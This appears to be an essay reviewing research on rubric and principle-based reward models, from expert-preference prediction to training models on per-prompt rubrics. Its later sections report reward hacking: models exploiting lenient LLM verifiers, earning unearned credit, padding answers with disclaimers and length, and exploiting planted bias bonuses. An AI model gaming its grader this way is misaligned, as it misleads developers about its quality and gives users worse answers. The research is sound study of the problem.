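Judges of research proposals have to predict how work that nobody has done will turn out, whereas judges of fiction can read the finished story. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the preferences of AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests have missed. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

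The researchers had a written rubric, but before discussion they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some of the rubric's instructions were fairly specific, such as to penalise a proposal that added nothing to a well-known paper and to ignore a poor choice of dataset. But the scale itself was evaluative, with a 5 meaning an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher and a 1 meaning a typical idea from a language model.

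Baig and colleagues then selected pairs on which experts were more likely to agree, keeping the 92 where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. From other researchers' scores, the team estimated that experts would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The figure was 83% when they compared only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covered just 50 pairs. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored 41%.

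A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs. It would do as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time, but if 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would. Fable 5's score is therefore weak evidence that it has any of the experts' judgement. Its drop to 48% when the researchers limited how much it could reason is somewhat better evidence.

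The pairs also overlap, because they contain only 50 proposals and four of these appear ten times each. One researcher's preferences decided the correct answer in about 40% of the pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing one of the four common proposals, 52 pairs remained. On those, their estimate of expert agreement fell to 70% and Fable 5's score rose to 62%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to eight. The full test is large enough to suggest that most models were well behind the experts, but too small to rank the models or to measure precisely how far the best one trailed the experts.

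Models that were strong at other tasks weren't clearly better at this one. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance here, scoring 51% and 48%, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The experts may not have reached considered opinions. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader worked out that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had reasoned briefly and couldn't search the web. More time might change both the experts' verdicts and the models' ability to predict them.

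### The same judges with criteria, examples or neither

Baig and colleagues also ran the comparison that could help separate tacit standards from badly stated ones. Every model judged the pairs with no help, with the experts' rubric, with examples, and with both the rubric and examples. The examples came from 30 of the 45 questions, and the models judged proposals written for other questions. The table shows the average for the 19 models and the results for four of them.

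| Help given | Average of 19 models | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 46% | 46% | 58% | 52% |
| Rubric | 52% | 60% | 51% | 59% | 56% |
| Examples | 54% | 54% | 35% | 65% | 63% |
| Both | 55% | 59% | 41% | 66% | 64% |

The rubric raised the scores of 15 of the 19 models. Examples alone did better than the rubric for 12 models, but the average difference was only two percentage points, or about two pairs. If expertise could be conveyed only through examples, the examples should have had a clearer advantage. But the average model did little better than guessing with either kind of help, so the comparison mostly shows that neither conveyed much of the experts' standard.

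The examples also included the experts' written comments, so a model given examples had some of the experts' stated reasons as well as their verdicts. Each expert was identified by a code, and the model had to predict a particular expert's preference. It could therefore improve by learning that one person liked a certain technique, without learning what makes a proposal good. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models often used the examples in this way.

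Some failures occurred because the models disregarded a clear instruction, not because the rubric misstated the experts' standard. Such failures can make a sound criterion look useless. Under the rubric, judges were to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals answered well enough. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that this consideration still drove 42% of their predictions. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, so it must have got only about four of the 18 right.

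### What experts know and cannot list

The experts' recorded discussions suggest another reason why the rubric had so little effect. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%. Another 21% came from different views on how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work.

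Much of the disagreement between these experts is therefore about facts, rather than tastes they can't express or criteria they have stated badly. They may all accept that a good proposal is likely to work, but disagree about whether this one is. An expert who has seen a similar method fail can say so in a sentence, but nobody can put every such fact into a rubric beforehand. Examples from thirty questions won't contain most of those facts either, which may be why the examples helped so little.

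Models can do much better when they can find out the facts for themselves. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research judgement by giving models a fixed problem and letting them choose experiments, see the results and choose again. A separate program wrote the code, so programming skill wouldn't affect the outcome. *TasteVal* measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert's attempt at each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

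This doesn't contradict the poor results on proposals. Models in Sherburn's test didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving, and they could learn from a bad experiment before choosing the next. Success also depended on results rather than experts' approval, so a model could do better than the experts. In a test of agreement with experts, a model loses a point for correctly rating a proposal as promising if the experts dislike it.

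No experiment can prove readers of fiction wrong, so the comparison between criteria and examples matters more there. A fairer comparison would remove comments and names from the examples. It would also let experts revise their criteria after seeing them fail, as Clifford and colleagues had models do with extracted principles. And it would need far more pairs than the 92 in the test of research proposals. With that many, two conditions would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points for luck to be an unlikely explanation. With the 2,480 test pairs that Fein and colleagues collected, a difference of three points would be enough.

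## Training models on written principles and rubrics

The rubric for judging AI safety proposals had to cover all 45 questions, and it did little to help language models. Developers can also write a separate rubric for each prompt and use it to grade or train a model. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula turns those decisions into a reward.

### From a constitution to a reward

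Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early attempt to train a model on written principles. A language model used a list of principles to revise its own answers and then to choose between pairs of answers. These choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting models behaved at least as well as models trained on human feedback about harm.

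But Wang and Xiong (2025) point out in *AUTORULE* that the principles did not serve directly as a reward. The principles guided the choices, and a model trained on those choices provided the reward. We can therefore learn from the constitution what the developers wanted, but not exactly what they rewarded.

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI came closer to a readable reward. They broke safety policies into simple propositions, such as "the answer contains an apology", and fitted a weighted sum of them, much as Goldberg fitted sums to psychologists' ratings. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that the method greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests while keeping the model helpful.

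Safety is easier to capture in written rules than quality in general, because a company can decide for itself what its chatbot should refuse, whereas a rule about what makes a medical explanation good has to match a standard that people already have.

### Grading an answer against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the approach to medicine and science. The team, at the data company Scale AI, gave each prompt its own rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria. For each criterion, an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

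reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w_k)

A criterion's weight w is 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if it is important, 0.3 if it is optional and 0.9 if it describes a pitfall to avoid. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler, and the model's answer covers everything except the daily limit.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the dose depends on the child's weight | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
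| States the daily limit | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Lists signs that call for a doctor | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving one dose for all toddlers | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.9 | | 2.2 |

The reward is 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each prompt, and their training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If the average were 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.10, this answer would be 1.6 standard deviations above average, and training would make the model more likely to write similar answers.

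With equal weights, the answer would score 3/4, or 0.75, which is almost the same. In one of the team's experiments, the choice of criteria again mattered more than the weights. Removing the importance labels raised the trained model's test score from 37.2% to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

### Who writes the rubric

Writing rubrics can take a lot of work. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Gunjal and colleagues instead had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 prompts, and gave the models a reference answer for each prompt.

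One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but treatment should start with about 150 because correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric requires an answer to use the right formula, recommend about 150 units and explain why the correction should be partial. These criteria are precise because whoever wrote the rubric already had the answer.

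The team trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward. Training with the best rubric method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on the judge's 1-to-10 rating of each answer. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as 30%.

The method that worked best overall had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula to add up separate verdicts. Since that judge could weigh the criteria in any way or consider things outside them, the result is better evidence that rubrics help judges than that rubrics can replace judges.

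Another experiment compared ways of producing the reward, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric rows use the single rating.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
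| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric produced nearly two thirds of the largest gain. Turning that answer into a rubric added another four points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference answer alone, but its lead in their table is only 0.3 points. Model-written rubrics matched human ones only when the model had a reference answer to work from.

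HealthBench also grades answers by rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. A model's score may therefore have risen partly because the model learned which answers GPT-4o mini marks as meeting a criterion. The multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem, and the gain on them was much smaller.

### One list of rules for every prompt

Wang and Xiong's method, AutoRule, produces a single list of rules for all prompts. Like Inverse Constitutional AI, it starts from recorded preferences. The researchers took 256 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, why the preferred answer in each pair was better. They then had it extract rules from its reasoning and merge similar ones, which left 25. They made a second list, with 20 rules, from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that human experts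 had judged.

The MT-Bench rules matched people's choices between 72% and 87% of the time, and about 80% on average. One of the most accurate rules called for detailed step-by-step explanations and calculations. The least accurate called for strict adherence to the user's specified format. The UltraFeedback rules matched that dataset's labels about 75% of the time on average, but those labels came from a language model.

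These accuracy figures don't show how many pairs each rule could decide. The rules also overlapped more than their wording suggests. Even the conciseness rule, which was least like any on the other list, agreed with one of that list's rules 76% of the time. The small language model that checked whether answers obeyed the rules may have tended to pass answers that seemed good overall, whatever the rule.

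That model, the verifier, wasn't very consistent. When it applied the same rule to the same answer 100 times, it gave its more common verdict about 83 times on average. Two of its verdicts on the same case would therefore agree a little over 70% of the time, or more if its consistency varied widely between cases.

For training, Wang and Xiong rescaled the share of rules that an answer satisfied and added it to the score from an ordinary reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate, adjusted so that longer answers had no advantage, was 21.6%, compared with 16.8% for the best model trained without the rules. On UltraFeedback prompts the gain was only about one percentage point. On MT-Bench the score for the model's second replies rose from 7.38 to 7.83 out of 10, while the score for its first replies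 fell slightly, from 7.98 to 7.88.

However, the verifier counted a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise, a requirement the researchers had added to every rule by hand. In two runs without this requirement, the adjusted win rates were 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than training without rules. One of those runs had a higher unadjusted win rate than the full method, so the extracted rules may have helped mostly by making answers longer. The paper describes these runs inconsistently, and a change in scaling may account for part of the drop. But the results are weak evidence that the 25 rules alone produced the gain.

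The source of the rules mattered less. When Wang and Xiong extracted them from DeepSeek-R1's final explanations instead of its reasoning, the adjusted win rate was 19.7%. They suggest that the reasoning contained more specific points, while the explanations were closer to summaries.

### A principle supplied at the time of use

Developers who already know what they want can write it down as a principle instead of extracting rules from preferences. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a principle, a prompt and several answers as input. The model can reward brevity for a customer service chatbot and detail for a research assistant without retraining.

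The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for testing. Ten language models wrote answers meant to follow each test principle, four other models ranked the answers, and two people checked each combined ranking. RewardAnything put 81.9% of pairs in the right order under principles that were not used in its training. The model it started from scored 71.3%, and GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 82.5%. When the team left the principles out of training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%.

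A language model can therefore learn to apply new principles, which helps with the problem of who decides when a rule applies. But the right answer in this test was the one that best followed the stated principle, as judged mainly by other language models. The test didn't measure whether the principles describe what people prefer.

The team also tested a single principle on RM-Bench, where judges must often choose between a short correct answer and a wrong answer with more detail and better formatting. RewardAnything was given the principle that factual accuracy comes before presentation and length, and it chose correctly 86.4% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the best competitor. The principle is general, since it worked for conversation, mathematics, programming and safety. But it fits this benchmark especially well because the wrong answers were designed to look good, and it would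 be less useful for choosing between two accurate explanations.

Finally, the team used one detailed principle to train a chatbot on 2,000 prompts without collecting any preferences. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, suggest alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. After training, the chatbot refused slightly fewer safe requests and was more considerate when it refused unsafe ones. As with OpenAI's safety rules, the developers chose the standard, so the experiment shows that they can communicate a standard to a model but doesn't show that they have discovered one.

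### The trade between generality and fit

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains why general and specific rules fail in different ways. A prompt only partly reveals what someone wants. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor or a patient asked it. The researchers therefore divided predicting a preference into working out the context and judging the answers in that context.

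Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers in the actual context c. Let D_c be the difference that a model predicts in that context, and D_g the difference that it predicts in the context it has guessed. Then

|Δ − D_g| ≤ |Δ − D_c| + |D_c − D_g|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the context. The second is the error from guessing the context wrongly. Suppose the longer paracetamol answer is better by 2 points for a parent, and the model would predict 1.5 if it were told a parent was asking. Instead, it guesses that a pharmacist is asking and predicts −0.5. Its total error is 2.5, of which 0.5 comes from poor judgement and 2 from the wrong guess.

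A more specific context reduces the error in judgement but is harder to guess. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, a context that names the preferred answer. Any judge could apply it perfectly, but finding the right context would be as hard as writing the answer. The rubric for sodium bicarbonate comes close to this because it requires a dose of about 150 units.

To test whether models use context, the team had GPT-4 Turbo create pairs of answers in which the better answer depended on the context. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer suits a student who needs nutritional and historical facts, and the other suits one writing about the food industry. The table shows how often a judge picked the intended answer.

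| Context given to the judge | Applies to | GPT-4 Turbo | Model trained on such contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion for the answer | One prompt | 90% | 99% |
| A scenario behind the request | One prompt | 75% | 96% |
| A profile of the user | Every prompt | 74% | 80% |

Without context, both judges were right about half the time on the single-prompt tests. More specific contexts led to more accurate judgements, as the argument predicts. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the pairs for the profile test. Its profiles were also tidier than real people's preferences. But a single profile improved predictions across many prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo could use 32 choices to infer a profile that gave most of the original's benefit. With these inferred profiles, the specially trained model was right 76% of the time, compared with 53% without any profile.

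An experiment on real choices from Chatbot Arena was less encouraging. The specially trained model predicted 77.2% of the choices without added context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, accuracy rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, its context raised accuracy to 90.9%. Nearly all of the gain depended on GPT-4 seeing the person's choice, which a developer predicting a new choice doesn't have.

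### Better lists and better rubrics

A well-chosen general list can still help. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, built one from only 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model proposed criteria, checked whether applying them led to the preferred answer, and revised them if it didn't. The researchers then selected a varied set of about 60 criteria, organised it under five headings and used it for every prompt.

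With this list, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test of reward models. A conventional reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.2%. This is the strongest evidence here for general written criteria, since the model with the list did better on prompts that the researchers hadn't used to write it. But the Qwen model would have scored about 74.4% without the list, so the list added 6.5 points. Comparing 70 pairs with 26 million leaves out the great deal that the Qwen model had already learned from other data.

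Gunjal and colleagues had less success with a fixed list of criteria such as conciseness and correct information, which did worse than their prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute the gap to requirements and likely mistakes that were particular to each prompt and that the fixed list didn't cover. Their list was cruder than Xie and colleagues', and they used it to train a model rather than to judge existing answers, so the two results are compatible.

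Chen and colleagues cite a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria will fail completely for some possible standard of quality. Such a set might still work for the standards people actually have, which may be far more regular than some of those the proof allows.

Rubrics for individual prompts avoid this limit, but somebody has to write them well. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Some criteria were implicit in the request, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people.

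Judges without rubrics mostly scored between 40% and 50%, and systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Accuracy was about 27 points higher with the human rubrics than with model-written ones, which would put it at roughly 85%. Giving the models more computation to write their rubrics didn't close the gap. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary prompts. Several of the models they tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

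Still, the human rubrics are important evidence that people can say in advance what would make an answer good, at least when they know the particular request. They wrote the criteria before seeing the answers, and a language model could then use them to predict choices it had previously got wrong. However, a senior reviewer had removed subjective criteria, so the rubrics mostly covered requirements that an answer clearly meets or fails.

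Other work in 2026 found similar weaknesses in generated rubrics. *RubricRAG* compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones and found that the models often captured the general aim but missed detailed clinical criteria. Showing a model rubrics for similar questions helped more than showing it randomly chosen rubrics. In *C2*, a reward model became less accurate when it used its own rubrics. Training improved the rubrics, and an 8-billion-parameter model then reached 78.5% on average, as high as it scored with rubrics from a model four times its size.

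Even rubrics written by people can be incomplete. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria for qualities or mistakes the rubric missed. It improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Some criteria apparently become obvious only when someone sees the answers, and Isenberg thought critics found their reasons in the same way.

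### A general procedure for writing particular rules

Using prompt-specific rubrics seems to concede a great deal to particularism. Recommending 150 units is a merit in one answer but could be a dangerous mistake in another. If every prompt needs new criteria, no single list of features makes answers good across all prompts.

But many of these criteria follow from a general principle and some facts. "Recommend a safe dose" applies to every prompt about medicine, and the patient's condition determines which dose is safe. Beardsley similarly argued that the specific merits of artworks fall under a few general ones. A particularist must show that what counts as a merit varies even after we account for such facts. The medical rubrics don't show this, because most of their variety comes from differences between patients and illnesses.

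This reply works less well for a poem. "The last line should be plain" may be a sensible criterion for one elegy, but it is hard to derive from a general principle without first judging what that elegy needs. Legal writing may be similarly difficult. Chen and colleagues report that, on legal tasks, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while direct comparisons between answers had a correlation of 0.91. The experts could recognise better work but couldn't write separate criteria that captured what made it better.

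A procedure that reliably wrote good rubrics for every kind of prompt would be a general way to derive standards of quality from requests. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt to train one. A language model reads a prompt and writes a rubric, and a judge model uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Training rewards both models when the judge's choice matches the recorded preference.

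Such a function might not be a principle that anyone could state. The rubric writer's weights would be as hard to read as an ordinary reward model's, although people could read each rubric and object to it before the model wrote an answer. Particularists could also claim the procedure as a success, since they believe that a good critic has a trained ability to see what matters in each case. The procedure would count against them only if it turned out to rely on a manageable set of principles.

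The evidence doesn't yet show that a procedure of this kind works reliably. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, model-written rubrics matched human ones when they were written with the help of an expert answer, or a stand-in for one, that already settled much of the question. Without that help they were worse, and on Zhang and colleagues' difficult pairs they were much worse. People did far better on those pairs, but nobody has written down how they chose their criteria. The best results also come from medicine, science and requests with clear requirements, so they are weak evidence about whether any procedure could write a good rubric for a poem before anyone had read it.

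## What happens when a model is optimised against a rule

Even if a rubric identifies the better of two existing answers nearly every time, training a model against it can make the model's answers worse, because training also favours answers that meet the rubric in ways its writer didn't foresee.

Suppose the first relevant fact in an answer is worth 4 points to readers, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The fifth adds nothing, and each later fact does more harm than the one before, because readers have to search harder for what they need.

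| Facts in the answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to readers | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Among ordinary answers, which might contain one to four facts, the rule "prefer the answer with more facts" could match readers' judgements for every pair in which the numbers differ. A model trained on this rule would keep adding facts, and an answer with nine might be worthless to readers but get the highest score yet. Tests on ordinary answers would not reveal this problem, because none of those answers has more than four facts.

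Mistakes in applying a rule also matter more during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in grading a fixed set of answers only add noise, while a systematic error becomes an incentive once a model trains on the grades. If an LLM judge wrongly credits one answer in 100, its accuracy on ordinary answers falls by only one percentage point. But a model in training writes several answers to each prompt, and undeserved credit can rank one of them above the rest, so the model learns to write more answers like it.

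### The point at which quality starts to fall

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for learned reward models. They trained against one reward model, the proxy, and used another, the "gold" model, to stand in for true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as training continued. A higher proxy score therefore means a better answer up to the peak and a worse one beyond it, the same pattern as the values in the table.

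Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on medical rubrics. GPT-4o mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when the score from Claude reached 31.2%. Claude's scores then declined while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

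A stricter judge gives lower marks throughout, but strictness alone can't explain why its marks fell while the other judge's rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors might still have changed as the answers changed. The answers are further evidence of a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

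### Credit that the answer has not earned

A rising score can mislead because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to measure these two problems separately. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. During training, a single LLM judge, the verifier, decided which criteria each answer met. The verifier was either GPT-4o mini (the weak one) or GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model (the strong one). A panel of three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verifiers' decisions but played no part in training.

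The researchers counted the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, but that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier and subject | Share of new credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|
| Weak, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

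The rise in the share of new credits that were mistaken is better evidence of reward hacking than the level of that share. A careless verifier's verdicts vary at random, so many of its new credits would be mistaken even if training had no effect. Some of the rise could have come from the model running out of real improvements to make, which would leave mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. But the weak verifier's score kept rising until the end of training, after the panel's score had peaked, and larger models with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same pattern.

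If the aim is to meet rubrics, training with the weak verifier was still better than no training, although some of the gain was later lost. The share of the medical rubrics that the whole panel agreed the answers met rose from 24.6% before training to 37.9% at step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% on HealthBench and ended at 31.6%.

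Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 undeserved credits. About a third went to answers that met only part of a criterion, as when a rubric requires the daily limit of paracetamol and the reason for it, but the answer gives only the limit. Another third went to points that the answer implied or the verifier inferred. The rest went to answers that were on the right topic but made a different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A better verifier therefore reduces the problem but may still make the same kinds of mistake.

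Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted specific biases. They gave a small Qwen model a bonus whenever its answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself, and separately tracked the score without the bonus. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments. In the other two, the researchers suspect that the model produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

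Hacking began soonest when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers. In the instruction-following experiments, the odds of the rewarded words appearing early in training were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began around step 116. For self-praise, the odds were only 0.53 times as high, and hacking began around step 478. The pattern rests on only six cases, but it is a problem for extracting principles from preferences, because a feature becomes a candidate principle when it accompanies the answers people prefer.

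### What the rubric leaves out

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong verifier. When the panel of three models judged by the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

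The judges without the rubrics also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 (rounded) |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

After training, the model's answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The most likely reason is that the rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on things it should avoid. The share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. The biggest gain was on criteria for disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.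 A model can add such advice to any answer, whether or not the patient needs a doctor.

The number of false statements also rose. In the researchers' analysis, answers that met more of the criteria for what to include tended to make more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. A rubric that gives a point for each correct fact and deducts nothing for a false one rewards saying more, even when this adds errors.

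Sibley conceded that neutral descriptions can rule a quality out, which suggested that rules against bad answers would be easier to write than rules for good ones. That may be true of any single rule, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that while a rubric can list the facts an answer needs, it can hardly list all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. If the rubric omits even one of these failings, training can push the model towards it.

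The judges without the rubrics still had five general qualities to assess, each with a description. An answer earned full marks for conciseness, for example, if "every sentence earns its place". The instructions also said that an answer listing many items and getting several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. They may therefore have exaggerated the preference for the original model. The comparison was between about 26 specific criteria per prompt and five general ones, and judges using the general ones found a decline that did not show up in scores on the specific ones. This favours general standards, though the five are plainly evaluative and nobody had trained the model to satisfy them.

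The decline was smaller elsewhere. On science questions with the strong verifier, overall quality fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65 under the weak one. On HealthBench prompts, the medical model's overall score fell by 0.24. The greater weight that HealthBench's rubrics put on things to avoid can't explain this smaller fall, because the model had not trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these scores didn't see them. The difference must come from the questions. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model on rubrics with more penalties, so the imbalance in its training rubrics remains a plausible but untested explanation for the decline.

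### A merit in one sentence and a fault in every sentence

In fiction, a model can satisfy a rule that readers endorsed and still write badly. In *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist examined stories by DeepSeek-R1 and found them full of "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for flashy phrases that catch the reader's attention. Scott Alexander quoted some examples when he discussed the essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026. In one, a jar of laughter breaks and a character "found the sound pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". In another, a woman's shadow comes loose from her feet and she finds it coiled under the kitchen table.

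Either image might improve a story if it were the only one, and a reader could reasonably prefer that story to a plainer version. A developer who collected many such choices would find that readers are more likely to prefer stories with striking images. But a model trained on that rule would be rewarded for putting an image in every sentence, and then none of them would stand out. The effect of an image depends on the sentences around it, as holists about reasons would expect.

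The developer could fix this part of the problem by capping the number of images per page, or by asking judges to compare whole stories instead of passages. Neither change would address repetition from one story to the next. Alexander quotes another writer, Coagulopath, who says that after about ten of R1's stories a reader can recognise the style on sight. A judge who sees only one pair of stories can't tell that the model wrote a similar opening for everybody else. An opening with a shadow under the table may deserve its high score, but scores for single stories can't reflect the fault of writing such openings habitually.

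Optimising a model against the rule also helps to make the rule obsolete. Readers liked the images partly because they were unusual, and they stop being unusual once a popular model produces them by the million. Walden argued that standards of taste change as people discuss what is beautiful, but here they may change because a model has been following the existing standard.

Alexander attributes the style to limited ability and strong pressure to please. He thinks R1 and an experimental OpenAI model with a similar style probably learned from the ratings of people with little training in literature. He argues that a small model under that pressure picks up easy tricks, such as joining an abstract noun to a concrete one or using words like "echo" and "whisper". He sees bad taste as the overuse of tricks that are easy to perform and impress inexperienced audiences. This explanation fits the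 examples well, but Alexander is guessing how the models were trained, and nobody in this exchange tested whether different raters would have produced a different style.

He also argues that he can't give a short list of what distinguishes the best human poetry, because if he could, R1 could memorise the list and write great poems. That doesn't follow, because a short rule can be easy to check but very hard to satisfy. For example, anyone can memorise the rule "The poem must read the same backwards" and still be unable to write a good palindrome. The stories do show that a list of features a model can easily produce is a poor target, even if every item on it is a merit.

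### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, Rubric Dropout, which removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer to a prompt, so the comparison between answers stays fair. A heading that satisfies "well organised" then earns a reward only when that criterion is included, whereas an answer that is better in many respects will probably score well whichever criteria remain.

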